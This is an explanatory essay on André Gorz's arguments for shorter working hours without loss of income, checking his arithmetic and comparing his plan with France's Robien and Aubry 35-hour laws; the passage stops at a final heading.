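# André Gorz's case for shorter working time and the French 35-hour week

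## Who was André Gorz, and why did he want everyone to work less?

André Gorz (1923–2007) was a philosopher and journalist in France who argued that automation was shrinking the amount of paid work, and that society should share out what remained by cutting everyone's hours without cutting their income. He was a friend of Jean-Paul Sartre and sat on the editorial board of Sartre's review, *Les Temps Modernes*. According to *André Gorz, de l'existentialisme au salut par les TIC* (Flipo, 2017), he also wrote about economics for almost twenty years, under the name Michel Bosquet, in *Le Nouvel Observateur*, a weekly he helped to found. He was close to the CFDT, one of France's large union confederations, and to the Italian left. *André Gorz, passeur des textes du mouvement ouvrier italien* (Marty, 2024) traces how his exchanges with Italian unionists and radicals between 1960 and 1980 shaped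 his idea of self-management, the running of work by the people who do it. Germany mattered more to him later. Most of the essays in *Capitalisme Socialisme Écologie* (1991) first appeared there, when German unions, Social Democrats and Greens were arguing about the future of work. In *Adieux au prolétariat* (1980), Gorz gave up the hope that industrial workers would take over production. He linked automation to a much shorter working life in *Les Chemins du paradis* (1983) and made his longest case for working less in *Métamorphoses du travail* (1988). In *Misères du présent, richesse du possible* (1997), he came round to an unconditional income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

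In 1998 and 2000, France's left-wing government passed the Aubry laws, named after the employment minister Martine Aubry, which cut the legal working week from 39 hours to 35. Gorz had been calling for this kind of general cut in hours since the early 1980s, though he wanted a far larger one.

### More output from fewer hours

Gorz's argument starts from West German statistics. In *Revenu et emploi*, a May 1987 article for Alternatives économiques, he reported that West Germany's market output (what paid labour produces outside public administration) had grown 3.02-fold in thirty years, while the total number of hours its people worked was 27% lower in 1985 than in 1955. If both figures cover the same sectors, output per hour had risen about fourfold (3.02 divided by 0.73). Gorz expected the total hours worked for pay each year to fall by a further 30 to 40% within fifteen to twenty years.

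That forecast assumed a much faster fall than the past record showed. A fall of 27% over thirty years is about 1% a year, while a fall of 30% in twenty years needs nearly 2% a year and 40% in fifteen years needs more than 3%. Gorz expected the microchip to speed up the fall. He gave his figures in a paper for a trade-union symposium in Brussels in December 1986, which he later put at the back of *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989), the English edition of *Métamorphoses du travail*. He cited a German union estimate that industry and services were using only 5% of the new technology that would be available by 2000. He put productivity growth across the economy at 3 to 4% a year and growth in the output of commercial goods and services at about 2%. He concluded that the economy needed roughly 2% less labour each year, the top of the 1 to 2% range those figures imply.

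He then took 2% a year to mean 22% less work after ten years and about a third less after fifteen. In fact, a 2% annual decline compounds to 18% after ten years and 26% after fifteen; his figures match 2% annual growth. The mistake doesn't change the direction of his argument, but it made the problem look more urgent than his premises warranted.

Four years later, Gorz cited newer German figures. Between 1960 and 1990, the full-time working year fell from 2,150 hours to 1,650, a drop of 23%, while the volume of work fell 28% and output per hour tripled. If full-timers had kept working 2,150 hours a year, there would have been about 28% fewer full-time jobs. Because the working year shortened, the loss was nearer 6 or 7%. Germany had already been sharing out its work on a large scale, through longer holidays and shorter weeks, without anyone describing it as a break with capitalism. Gorz could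 therefore present his proposal as continuing a trend that had run since the start of the century, in which real incomes rose while hours fell.

Fourel and Gollain (2014) report in *André Gorz* that several critics used employment statistics to dispute Gorz's premise that employment had to shrink, and accused him of generalising too far. Attac, a campaign group sympathetic to him, grants that he first put the thesis in a partly contestable form. The dispute depends on how fast output grows, because the volume of work falls only while output per hour grows faster than output. If people find enough new things to buy, the volume of work need not fall.

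### The dual society

If the amount of work needed does fall, Gorz saw two extreme ways of dealing with the hours saved. One is to keep full-time work, all year and throughout working life, as the norm. He argued that people with stable full-time jobs would then become a privileged minority with good pay, union protection and careers, while a growing population of unemployed, temporary and seasonal workers would have none of these. He called the result a dual society. He cited Wolfgang Lecher, a researcher at the German union federation's institute, who projected that within about ten years a quarter of the workforce would have permanent skilled jobs in large firms, another quarter would have insecure, badly paid jobs, and the remaining half would be unemployed or living from odd jobs. Gorz added that 51% of economically active French people aged 18 to 24 already belonged to that last group.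 This figure is weaker evidence than he took it to be, because young people looking for a first job are a poor guide to the whole workforce.

In 1987 Gorz accepted a minimum income for people excluded from work as a humanitarian stopgap, since it would relieve their poverty. But he objected that it left them still divided from people with jobs and vulnerable to the next tax revolt. At the time, he also thought everyone should keep a duty to work, because asking nothing of some people tells them that society can do without them.

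The other course was to reduce hours for everyone, including managers and specialists, in planned steps and without loss of real income, until full-time work came to about 1,000 hours a year. Albin Chalandon, then chairman of the oil company Elf, had argued in *Le Monde* that nobody could manage properly on less than sixty hours a week. Gorz answered that high-technology firms already gave their best people study trips, seminars and sabbaticals, which in effect shortened their working hours. He also argued that because productivity rises slowest in skilled work, cutting hours there would create the most extra jobs and open them to people whom the existing holders were keeping out.

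### The new servants

The standard reply, even among Gorz's allies, was that the economy would create other work. Lionel Stoléru, an economist and politician, held that the money saved by using robots would pay for new jobs elsewhere, even if only in leisure. Edmond Maire, who led the CFDT for most of the 1970s and 1980s, expected neighbourhood services to provide a great many of them.

His answer depends on whether paying for a good or service saves time across society. People buy a domestic appliance or a fast-food meal because they can earn its price in less time than they would need to do the job themselves, and society as a whole gains time. But when a cleaner spends two hours on a flat to save two hours for an owner who could clean it herself, no time is saved overall. The owner benefits only if she can earn the cleaner's fee in less than two hours, which means she must earn more per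 hour than he does. A policy of creating such jobs therefore depends on maintaining a wide gap in pay. Gorz called the people who do these jobs the new servants, and noted that "domestic and personal servants" had made up 14% of Britain's working population between 1851 and 1911.

Gorz considered the rejoinder that the owner may do something more useful with her two hours than the cleaner could. He thought this might be partly true, but never entirely. Cleaning other people's flats prevents the cleaner from acquiring more advanced skills, so the arrangement helps to produce the difference in usefulness that is supposed to justify it. The owner is also paying partly for the pleasure of having someone serve her.

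The argument is sound where its test applies, but Gorz did not apply the test consistently. His list of servants' jobs in the United States includes fast-food staff, although he also gave fast food as an example of a service that saves time. It also includes nursing assistants, although elsewhere he classed care as useful work whose output nobody can measure. The argument also depends heavily on his assumption that a paid cleaner gets no more done in an hour than the client would. Where skill or equipment makes the paid worker faster, the service does save time and the argument no longer applies. It is strongest for errands that anybody can run. Céline Marty, a philosopher who has written at length on Gorz, applies it to such work in an interview, Marty and Holemans (2026), *To Save the Planet, We Must Liberate Time*, where her examples are dog walkers and sushi delivery drivers.

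### What the time was for

Besides reducing unemployment, Gorz wanted shorter hours to give people more room for what he called autonomous activity. By this he meant things they do freely, as ends in themselves, such as art, study, helping neighbours, or making and repairing objects. Whether something counts depends a good deal on time. Cooking a meal or bringing up a child is a chore for people in a hurry but can be a pleasure when they have time, especially if others share it. In the 1986 paper, Gorz argued that a full working week never leaves enough free time to start a project, but that a week of under 25 or 30 hours would. He did not think shorter hours would be enough on their own, because the entertainment industry could fill the free time, so he urged the unions to open local centres with courses, workshops and repair shops.

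Gorz argued that unpaid housework can be as hard as a job, so a campaign to share out employment has to share out housework too. Some activists wanted the state to pay housewives a wage. Gorz opposed this because it would turn housework into a servant's job and do nothing to make men take on their part. He valued employment outside the home because it gives women things the family does not. A woman who takes a job in a school canteen, for example, gains duties with a limit and standing as a citizen. If everyone worked fewer hours, both partners could have a job and time for the home. Gorz called shorter hours only a necessary condition for sharing housework, since they would not oblige men to do it.

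Gorz also had ecological reasons for wanting shorter hours. At a public debate in Paris in June 1972, he put forward the idea of degrowth, a deliberate reduction in production and consumption. Flipo sums up his position as "less but better". People who are short of time pay for things they might otherwise do for themselves or for one another, from home repairs to the care of an ageing parent. Gorz thought industrial growth had depended on that shortage of time, and that people with more time would stop paying for some of these things.

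Shorter hours might help the environment, but the benefit would depend on much more than the length of the working week. Gorz promised that purchasing power would hold, or even rise, as hours fell, and people with more time and the same money could consume either more or less. Vaillant (2025), in *L'autogestion, partout, tout le temps*, asks whether Gorz was right to think that people freed from capitalism would naturally keep their needs within what ecosystems can bear. Marty herself, in the interview with Holemans, says that people will spend their free time only on consumption if public libraries, sports grounds and local associations are allowed to decline.

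### Why some work would stay heteronomous

Gorz called paid work heteronomous when others, or the economic system, set its aims and methods, and he believed that a modern society could reduce such work but not do without it. A railway, a power grid or a factory supplied by dozens of distant plants needs thousands of people to carry out functions that an organisation has fixed in advance. None of them can see the whole, so they cannot run it by talking things over, as a small team can. Soviet planners had tried to overcome this problem with the Nazarova method, breaking an enterprise's Five-Year Plan down into a separate plan for every work station and pinning up the daily norms there. But a worker in a chemical complex of 30,000 people, often alone at her post and in charge of one operation among thousands, still had no experience of the common purpose she was supposed to be serving.

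This was a change from his 1967 book, in which, as Fourel and Gollain recall, Gorz still expected work to remain people's main activity and their main tie to society. Flipo notes that he also argued there that shorter hours change nothing by themselves, since a country could cut the week to 32 or even 24 hours and leave its social relations as they were. From 1980 he no longer believed that workers could manage the whole of production, and he shifted the struggle for freedom from controlling work to shortening it. He did see some good in heteronomous work, because employees owe the boss nothing more once the day's work is done, whereas family obligations don't end that way. He also didn't tell unions to stop trying to improve jobs, because he thought that people with a life outside work become more demanding at work.

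Some on the left took all this for a retreat. Marty disputes that in *L'écologie libertaire d'André Gorz* (2025), which draws on his published books and unpublished archives. On her reading, which Vaillant sets out in a review, self-management runs through Gorz's work from the 1950s to the 2000s. He applied it to the factory, then to the needs that a society chooses to satisfy, and finally to time, so his case for shorter hours extends his early socialism. She agrees that he stopped expecting people to recognise themselves completely in what they produce for society, but finds that he kept self-management as socialism's ultimate aim. She also argues that Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial institutions, enriched Gorz's thought when it was already formed. Fourel and Gollain give Illich a larger part in the change of 1980, and leave open whether it was a turning point.

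In a critical reading that La Vie des idées published in 2013, the sociologist Robert Castel supported a determined policy of shorter hours but rejected Gorz's later call for an "exodus" from the society of work, which he thought sociologically mistaken and politically dangerous.

Gorz's writing on schedules gives Marty's reading a good deal of support. He disliked cutting the same half-hour from everybody's day and preferred the example of Quebec's civil servants, who owed 140 hours a month and could arrange them almost as they pleased. But under his plan the reduction itself would come in steps fixed years ahead, with productivity targets for each branch of industry and programmes to move workers between branches. In 1987 he compared the planning this would require to France's planning in the 1950s and 1960s, which fits poorly with the word "libertarian" in Marty's title.

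## How could hours fall to 1,000 a year without loss of income?

Gorz wanted the full-time working year to fall from about 1,600 hours to 1,400, then 1,200 and finally 1,000 within fifteen to twenty years. At a seminar, French trade unionists told him that the economy could not afford this on full pay. They said rising productivity might pay for shorter hours, but wages would have to fall if he also wanted new jobs for the unemployed. Gorz published his reply to them in October 1989 in the monthly of a French union of the unemployed. A revised version became chapter 9 of *Capitalisme Socialisme Écologie*.

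Gorz thought the unionists were trying to share out gains that had already been distributed. Once last year's growth has gone into wages and profits, a new worker's pay has to come out of someone else's. But the growth of the next four years has not been distributed yet, so a society can decide in advance how much of it to take as shorter hours, new jobs and higher pay.

### Sharing out four years of growth

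Gorz assumed that over four years output would grow by 8% and hourly productivity by 12%, slightly less than the recent trend. He calculated that the economy would then need only 96% of its earlier working hours (100 + 8 − 12).

If everyone keeps a 39-hour week, 4% of the jobs disappear and the remaining staff can earn 12% more, which is roughly what had been happening in industry. If staff numbers stay the same, hours fall by 4% and pay rises by 8%, as in some public offices and the more advanced firms. If pay stays the same, staff can grow by 8%, about 1.8 million people, and the week can be 12% shorter. Gorz preferred a mixture in which 6% more people would work, the week could fall by 10%, to 35 hours, and pay could still rise by 2%.

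He got these figures by adding and subtracting percentages, which is only roughly right. Let output grow by g, hourly productivity by p and the number of staff by n. The hours an economy needs are its output divided by its output per hour, so they change by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + p). Dividing by the number of staff gives the change in hours per person:

(1 + g) / ((1 + p)(1 + n))

If pay keeps its share of output, pay per person changes by:

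(1 + g) / (1 + n)

The table gives Gorz's figures with the exact ones in brackets. It includes his calculations for an economy without growth, for which he assumed productivity would rise by 9%.

| Choice over four years | Staff | Hours per person | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output +8%: same hours | −4% (−3.6%) | 0 | +12% (+12.0%) |
| Output +8%: same staff | 0 | −4% (−3.6%) | +8% (+8.0%) |
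| Output +8%: same pay | +8% (+8.0%) | −12% (−10.7%) | 0 |
| Output +8%: mixture | +6% | −10% (−9.0%) | +2% (+1.9%) |
| No growth: same hours | −9% (−8.3%) | 0 | +9% (+9.0%) |
| No growth: same staff | 0 | −9% (−8.3%) | 0 |
| No growth: more staff | +4% | −13% (−11.8%) | −4% (−3.8%) |

The mixture actually gives a week of about 35 and a half hours. To get down to 35, employers would have to take on 7.4% more staff, and the pay rise would shrink to 0.5%. The 35-hour week would therefore cost a little more than Gorz claimed, but he was right on the main point that, on his assumptions, a country can shorten the week and reduce unemployment without anyone's pay falling.

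Dividing the second formula by the first gives 1 + p, so pay per hour rises exactly as fast as hourly productivity in every row of the table. With a productivity gain of 12%, hours can therefore fall by at most 10.7% without reducing anyone's pay, however fast output grows. If pay is unchanged, staff numbers can rise as fast as output but no faster.

Gorz's timetable of fifteen to twenty years is feasible if nearly all the gain in productivity goes into shorter hours. Going from 1,600 hours a year to 1,000 on the same pay requires hourly productivity to rise by 60%, which takes about 17 years at 12% every four years. In *Critique of Economic Reason*, Gorz also suggested that hours could fall by 8 to 10% every four or five years while real incomes rose at the same rate. At the slow end of that range, productivity has to grow by 3.3% a year, which is within his estimate of 3 to 4%, but reaching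 1,000 hours would take about 28 years. At the fast end, productivity has to grow by about 5% a year, which is above his estimate. His own figures therefore don't support both rising incomes and a quick move to 1,000 hours.

How quickly hours could fall without loss of income depends on productivity growth. At only 1% a year, reaching 1,000 hours would take 47 years. In *Un raté dans la Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, Harribey (2020) criticises a French citizens' assembly for rejecting a proposal to cut the legal week from 35 hours to 28 over ten years without loss of pay. That would have required productivity growth of about 2.3% a year.

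### The dispute with Lipietz over pay

Most economists who favoured shorter hours, including those on the left, expected people to give up some pay. Alain Lipietz, an economist of the alternative left, thought people should receive only 70% of their former pay for the hours they stopped working. He added that the pay cuts would have to be steeper from 8,000 francs a month upwards if everyone earning up to twice the minimum wage was to keep their full purchasing power.

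Gorz replied with his zero-growth case, in which a country stops growing because it wastes less and makes things that last. If it also wants 4% more people in work, it has to divide the same output among more workers, so hours fall by 13% and pay by 4%. Each worker is then still paid for 9 of the 13 points of lost hours, or about 70%, which is Lipietz's figure (the exact formulas give 67%). Gorz concluded that the 70% rule applies only where there is no growth.

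That conclusion goes too far. In an economy with Gorz's 8% growth in output and 12% in productivity, Lipietz's 70% rule would allow hours to fall by nearly 15% and staff to grow by 13%, with a loss of about 4% in pay. It would create twice as many jobs as Gorz's mixture, and a person who cared most about unemployment might choose it. Gorz, however, doubted that a complex economy could create many more than 8% new jobs in four years unless it multiplied unskilled ones. If he was right, the extra loss of pay would achieve little.

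His other reason was political. Without growth, he argued, the best-paid third of employees would have to accept pay cuts so that those at the bottom could keep their incomes. This third was also the most influential, and Gorz didn't believe they would support a policy that cost them money before they had discovered the value of the extra free time. Above all, the plan needed more skilled people, who are hard to recruit while paying them less. So he proposed to let output go on growing slightly for the first four years. The 32-hour week and a faster ecological conversion could follow in the next four.

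Gorz, an advocate of degrowth, was accepting growth of nearly 2% a year for the sake of an alliance, but by his own figures that growth could not last. Once the unemployed have found work, staff numbers can no longer rise. If hours still fall by 9% every four years while productivity rises by 12%, output grows by less than 2% over those four years. Cutting hours to 1,000 a year therefore brings growth close to zero, whether or not anyone chooses this for ecological reasons.

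Gorz had been less generous about pay in 1987. In his article for Alternatives économiques, he wrote that workers could not keep their full pay as their hours were cut while the country was still absorbing its existing unemployment, and that the loss should preferably vary with income. After that transition, cuts in hours would no longer reduce pay. By 1991 he held that people could keep their full pay from the start if output grew a little.

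The formulas show how much Gorz had changed his mind. In 1987 he put the rapid absorption of unemployment first, but two years later he accepted a slower pace to keep skilled employees on his side. The pace matters because pay per person falls only if staff numbers grow faster than output, a condition Gorz stated in his 1988 book, where he called a loss of income a temporary emergency measure. If output rises by 8% over four years, a government that wants to put 13% more people to work in that time has to ask for a pay cut, while one that settles for 6% does not.

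### The second cheque

This holds for an economy as a whole, but productivity rises quickly in banks and hardly at all in hospitals. Gorz warned that if each branch shortened its hours in line with its own gains, people might work 28 hours a week in a bank and 56 in a hospital for the same wage, so he wanted the same reduction for everyone.

If the hospital cuts hours by a quarter and its staff cannot work any faster, it needs 33% more of them (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). If it also raises hourly pay so that nobody loses income, its wage bill rises by 33% too. A highly automated factory, where wages make up perhaps 5 to 10% of costs, could absorb this increase. In building, teaching, farming or repair work, prices would rise far above those of factory goods, and people would throw away things they might otherwise have had repaired.

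Gorz took his solution, the "second cheque", from Guy Aznar, another French writer on work-sharing. Employers pay only for the hours people work, and a public fund makes up the lost pay. The economist Michel Albert had suggested something similar for part-time workers in 1982. If the country cut hours by 12%, a nurse who earned 8,000 francs a month would get 7,040 francs from her hospital and 960 from the fund. The hospital would need about 114 nurses to cover the shifts that 100 had covered before, but each would cost it 12% less, so its wage bill would stay the same and the fund would bear the whole cost of the new jobs.

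Gorz would have let the fund withhold the cheque for work he considered socially useless, such as jobs in gambling houses, luxury hotels and personal service. Self-employed craftspeople would receive a cheque based on their usual rates.

Financing the fund through a levy on wages would take back from workers the money it paid them. Aznar favoured a tax on the gains from robots, an idea that Austria's minister for social affairs, Alfred Dallinger, also supported. Gorz objected that the firms that automated would then be paying for everybody's second cheque and would have less reason to automate. This is a strong objection, because the whole scheme depends on rising productivity.

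Gorz proposed taxes on consumption instead, with different rates for different goods. In the early years, money already set aside for fighting unemployment could cover a good part of the cost. Later the taxes would fall most heavily on products that automation was making cheaper, and on goods such as fuel, cars, alcohol and throwaway packaging. A television that would have become cheaper, for example, would keep its old price, and the difference would go into the fund. Shops would also charge the taxes on imports, and exporters could deduct them, so domestic firms would not be at a disadvantage abroad. Gorz expected the taxes to gradually turn market prices into what he called political prices, through which a society states what it wants more or less of.

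Shannon (1997), in *As tasty as three-day-old bread*, a hostile review in the Australian paper *Green Left*, replied that consumption taxes are not "fiscally neutral" for working people. Shannon wrongly says Gorz argued that shorter hours reduce output, but the complaint about the tax is fair. Poorer households spend nearly all they earn, so a tax on spending takes a larger share of their income. The cheque is also proportional to the wage. At 12%, a manager on 24,000 francs receives 2,880 and a cleaner on 6,000 receives 720, while a pensioner pays the tax and gets nothing unless the state raises pensions too. Low rates on necessities would help, and so would a ceiling on the cheque, which Gorz mentioned only as a possibility. But his list of goods to tax included fuel, which many low-paid people need to drive to work.

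The fund also depends on part of firms' productivity gains going into lower costs, so that the tax can collect that part. But Gorz allowed unions to keep bargaining for higher hourly rates. If they win the whole gain in wages, costs don't fall and the tax makes goods dearer, so the second cheque buys less than intended. The tax is also meant to discourage people from buying certain goods, and the better it does this, the less money it raises.

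The second cheque would require large taxes. If households spend about as much on taxed goods as they earn from both cheques, a second cheque worth 12% of their income needs taxes of about 12% of that spending. At 1,000 hours a year, the fund would pay for 600 of the former 1,600 hours, or 37.5% of everyone's income.

### Hours by the year and by the lifetime

Gorz counted the norm by the year or longer so that people could take their free time in stretches long enough to build a house or start a theatre group. A thousand hours a year could mean working alternate weeks, or working 200 hours a month for five months and then taking seven months of paid leave. Over five years the norm would be 5,000 hours. Someone who kept working the existing 1,600 hours a year would finish in a little over three years and could take almost two years off with full pay.

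In the 1970s, the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson had gone further and proposed setting the norm for working hours over a whole lifetime. In Alternatives économiques, Gorz gave the example of 20,000 to 30,000 hours of work in return for a normal income throughout life, provided no break lasted longer than a certain number of years. That is about a third to a half of the 64,000 hours a person works in forty years at 1,600 hours a year.

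The lifetime target of 20,000 to 30,000 hours is also much bolder than the 1,000-hour year, although Gorz usually mentions them together. Forty years at 1,000 hours come to 40,000. He reached the lower figure by assuming only twenty or thirty years of work, which people could spread over forty or fifty years or pack into ten or fifteen. Someone who packed them would work about 2,000 hours a year, well above the full-time norm of 1990. Maintaining income on 20,000 to 30,000 hours instead of 64,000 requires hourly productivity to rise to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its starting level. At 12% every four years, that takes 27 to 41 years, compared with 17 for the 1,000-hour year, and by then the fund would be paying between 53 and 69% of people's lifetime income.

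Defenders of an income without any work requirement objected that such a system would need many officials to check how many hours each person owed. Gorz answered that pension funds already record how long each person has worked and what they have earned. The account he proposed would work the same way. Each period of work would earn points that entitle the holder to leave, paid at a rate based on average past earnings. Anyone who stayed away too long would get a letter giving them, say, three months to find a job. If the country ran short of nurses or bricklayers, it could suspend their leave or offer them extra points to come back.

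Paying people in advance would be harder than recording their hours. A pension is paid after the work is done, but Gorz would let people draw income before doing the work, and the fund would lose money when somebody emigrated or never went back. The power to suspend leave is also hard to reconcile with his aim of letting people plan their own lives, since a nurse could hardly arrange two years abroad if a staff shortage might cancel them. He admitted that he had not settled every detail, including whether to discourage people who had worked a lifetime's hours by the age of 35 from carrying on.

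Gorz credited the idea of such an account to another Swedish economist, Gösta Rehn, who proposed it during the reform of Sweden's old-age pensions in 1960. Under Rehn's "drawing right", people could take a long leave at any age as an advance on their retirement, and would then retire correspondingly later. The total amount of work need not change, so the scheme costs comparatively little. Gorz's version would cost much more, because he wanted to more than halve lifetime working hours as well as let people move free time around within their lives.

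### Fewer jobs than the sums suggest

Gorz did not expect the economy to match the figures in his table. He wrote that if parliament cut hours by 10%, employment would always rise by less than the 6% in his mixture. People with more time would do more for themselves and buy fewer services. They would also get more done per hour at work, if only because they would be absent less often.

The second effect can be large. Suppose the shorter week adds 3% to hourly productivity, on top of the 12% that Gorz assumed. The same 9% cut in hours then requires only 2.9% more staff, which halves the number of new jobs. Output is the same and each worker could be paid more, but the unemployed gain much less. Since nobody could forecast productivity closely enough to work out the right reduction in advance, Gorz wanted politicians to choose the reduction and let the economy adjust, as it had to the eight-hour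 day and paid holidays.

He wanted the cuts made in large steps for a similar reason. A cut of 2% a year would take less than ten minutes off the working day, and employers could recover it by having everyone work slightly harder. A cut of four or five hours a week, announced four or five years ahead, would force them to reorganise and hire.

The people losing jobs in steel or banking would lack the skills that hospitals or schools needed, so training for the unemployed had to begin well before the new hours took effect. Meanwhile, firms whose productivity was rising quickly would have too many staff, perhaps by 10% at the end of the period. Gorz suggested that they give these people paid hours for courses of their own choice, in a trade or an art, and increase those hours as the date approached. He left open whether the firm or the fund should pay.

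Unions and employers would have to write the productivity targets into agreements lasting several years, together with commitments on staffing and training. Gorz acknowledged that this required strong unions, but he hoped the bargaining would make them stronger. Unions would also have to restrain their wage demands. If existing employees took all the gains as wage rises before hours fell, nothing would be left to pay the newcomers, and the unionists' objection at the seminar would prove correct. Gorz thought unions would show this restraint if the people training for the new jobs were already members and had a say in the bargaining.

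## What part did Gorz play in the French debates, and what did he think of a 35-hour law?

The demand for a 35-hour week was older than Gorz's case for it. French unions and employers were already negotiating over shorter hours in 1979, a year before *Adieux au prolétariat* appeared. A dossier published that summer by the Institut Tribune Socialiste (1979) reports that gloomy job forecasts had weakened much of the resistance to the idea, in France and elsewhere in Europe. But the employers' federation, the CNPF, would discuss only the number of hours worked in a year. Annual counting lets a firm run long weeks when orders are high and short ones when they are low, without paying overtime. It can benefit employees instead if they decide when they work, and Gorz also came to want hours counted by the year, so that employees could take months off.

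### From chosen time to the Robien law

In 1980 Échange et Projets, a discussion club that Jacques Delors had founded in the 1970s, published *La révolution du temps choisi*. Its members used "chosen time" to mean the right to decide how to spread one's working hours over the week, the year or the working life. In a passage that Gorz later reprinted, the club proposed that the government invite unions and employers to talks, that the two sides sign a national framework agreement, and that each firm then negotiate its own working week. The firm-level talks would settle how to keep machines running as long as before, how pay should adjust and when new jobs would be created. The club admitted that this required stronger unions, and employers willing to discuss matters they regarded as theirs alone. In *Mutation technique et changement culturel*, Gorz (1995) still called the book an unsurpassed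 reference on the subject.

François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 with the 35-hour week in his programme. In January 1982 his government cut the legal week from 40 hours to 39, with no loss of pay, and added a fifth week of paid leave. The government had intended the 39-hour week as a first step, but went no further. The cut was 2.5%, which is about what Gorz thought employers could recover by having everyone work slightly harder. He also distrusted the Socialists' manner. According to Marty and Holemans, he responded to their promise to "change life" by writing in *Le Nouvel Observateur* that people did not want the party to change their lives for them.

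Unemployment stayed high, and the debate turned to who would pay for shorter hours. Guy Aznar proposed his second cheque, and Lipietz his 70% rule. Some Greens wanted pay to fall in proportion to hours, because they hoped people would buy less and make more things for themselves. Gorz pointed out that they thought full pay was possible but undesirable. Bernard Guibert suggested an income in three parts: an allowance for every citizen, a payment for the quantity of work and another for its quality. An association of unemployed and temporary workers asked for an income between jobs, in return for a promise to work a set number of hours a year if anyone offered them the work. Gorz supported this demand, which he saw as a claim to a shorter working year.

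Gilles de Robien, a centre-right deputy, got the first large incentive for cutting hours through parliament. Under the law of 11 June 1996, a firm that cut hours by 10% and took on 10% more staff paid 40% less in employer's social contributions for a year, and 30% less for the next six. If it cut hours by 15% and took on 15% more staff, the reductions were 50% and 40%. It had to keep the larger workforce for at least two years. A firm in trouble could also qualify by cutting hours to avoid redundancies. No firm had to take part, and pay was left to negotiation.

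### How the Aubry laws worked

The Socialists promised 35 hours without loss of pay and won the parliamentary election of 1997. The first Aubry law, of 13 June 1998, set the legal week at 35 hours from 1 January 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees, and from 1 January 2002 for the rest. The legal week determines when overtime begins, so people could still work longer if their employer paid the premium.

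Firms that cut working hours before the deadline could claim relief from social contributions. They had to cut hours by at least 10%, increase their staff by at least 6% (or save as many jobs) and maintain that staffing level for two years. The relief was a flat sum for each employee, which for the earliest firms fell from 9,000 francs in the first year to 5,000 in the fifth.

The first Aubry law required less hiring than the Robien law. A firm that cuts hours by 10% and hires 10% more people still has 99% of its former hours of work. If it hires only 6% more, it has 95.4%, and must produce nearly 5% more per hour to maintain its output. The first Aubry law therefore depended on people working more productively, while the Robien law hardly did.

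The second law, of 19 January 2000, confirmed the 35 hours and removed the minimum for hiring. An agreement only had to state how many jobs it would create or save. The relief became permanent and favoured low pay, falling from 21,500 francs a year for an employee on the minimum wage to 4,000 for anyone on 1.8 times the minimum or more. Firms could average the 35 hours over the year, up to a ceiling of 1,600 hours. For managers who organised their own time, they could count days instead of hours, up to 217 a year.

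Neither law required employers to maintain everyone's monthly pay. At the same hourly rate, cutting the week from 39 hours to 35 lowers monthly pay by 10.3%, so keeping it unchanged requires raising the hourly rate by 11.4%. Most agreements kept monthly pay unchanged, often in exchange for slower pay rises afterwards. The second law guaranteed that minimum-wage workers whose hours fell would keep their old monthly pay.

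### The laws beside Gorz's plan

| | Gorz's plan | Aubry laws |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 35 hours, then 32, and in the end 1,000 hours a year | 35 hours a week, or 1,600 a year |
| Notice | Four or five years | About 18 months for larger firms, three and a half years for small ones |
| Coverage | The same cut for everyone, managers included | Larger firms first; days instead of hours for many managers |
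| New jobs | Agreements on staffing and productivity in each branch and firm | 6% more staff as a condition of early relief; no minimum from 2000 |
| Lost pay | A public fund pays the employee | The employer pays, and the state reduces the employer's contributions |
| Funding | Taxes on consumption | Partly duties on tobacco and alcohol, a pollution tax and a levy on profits |
| Schedules | Employees choose, within limits | Collective agreements, with days off partly at the employee's choice |

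The first Aubry law's terms, a 10% cut in hours and a 6% increase in staff, exactly match the mixture that Gorz preferred. But Gorz calculated his 6% for a whole economy after four years of growth, and expected the real number of jobs to fall short of it, whereas the ministry's 6% was an entry requirement for a single firm, whether or not it was growing. The ministry could easily have arrived at 6% without reading Gorz, by starting from Robien's 10% and looking for terms that more employers would accept.

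Gorz wanted to reduce the full-time year from about 1,600 hours. The second Aubry law set its annual ceiling at about that level, so France would have reached only the starting point of his plan, and the laws provided for no further reduction.

For low-paid workers, the two methods of making up lost pay provide similar amounts. If an employee on 8,000 francs a month went from 39 hours a week to 35, Gorz's second cheque would be worth about 820 francs, while the first Aubry law gave her employer up to 750 francs a month. For a manager on 24,000 francs, the cheque would be about 2,460 francs, but the relief was still at most 750. The French scheme was less generous to high earners than Gorz's, which answers one of the objections to his plan.

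Gorz thought it important that firms never pay people for hours they don't work, because they can plan properly only if they know what labour really costs them. Under the Aubry laws, however, employers paid for 39 hours and got 35, and what this cost them depended on a scale of relief that changed over time. The short notice also left little time for the early training of unemployed people that his plan relied on.

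### How much influence did he have?

In the texts, Gorz borrows from Delors, not Delors from Gorz. In 1995 Gorz cited Delors's forecast that within 20 to 25 years a job would take up 40,000 hours of a lifetime instead of 70,000, and calculated that this meant an average of 1,000 hours a year. Gorz also wrote for the review of Delors's club, and Martine Aubry is Delors's daughter, but these connections do not establish that Gorz influenced the 1998 law through Delors.

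Gorz had an audience in France. The CFDT, to which he was close, pressed harder for work-sharing than any other union confederation. In March 1990 he spoke at the Cercle Condorcet, a Paris discussion circle, and *Le Monde diplomatique* printed a shortened version of the talk. That September the Labour Ministry's monthly, *Partenaires*, ran an interview with him, which he later reprinted as a chapter on employment policy. Aubry became minister of labour the following year, so her officials could easily have come across his ideas. But Lipietz and the trade unionists at his seminar, who agreed with him about shorter hours, disputed his claim about full pay, and none of these contacts shows that Aubry or her advisers took anything in the laws from him.

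In the preface to his 1991 essays, most of which had first come out in Germany, Gorz complained that their themes were repressed in France. He said the French cared only about catching up with German industry, and so ignored the questions that its success had forced Germans to ask. He also claimed that no French ministry, union or polling institute was studying how attitudes to work were changing. This was an exaggeration, since the Labour Ministry's magazine had just interviewed him, but his French reputation did rest on other things. In an interview at the end of 2006, which La Vie des idées (2013) quotes, he said that the British regarded him as an heir of Sartre, the Germans as a descendant of the Frankfurt School (the group of critical theorists around Adorno and Marcuse), and the French as a disciple of Illich.

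Gorz's role was probably to make shorter hours attractive to the left by explaining what the free time was for. The government had closer models for the 35-hour law's mechanisms in the Robien law and in twenty years of union and Socialist demands.

### A warning before the law

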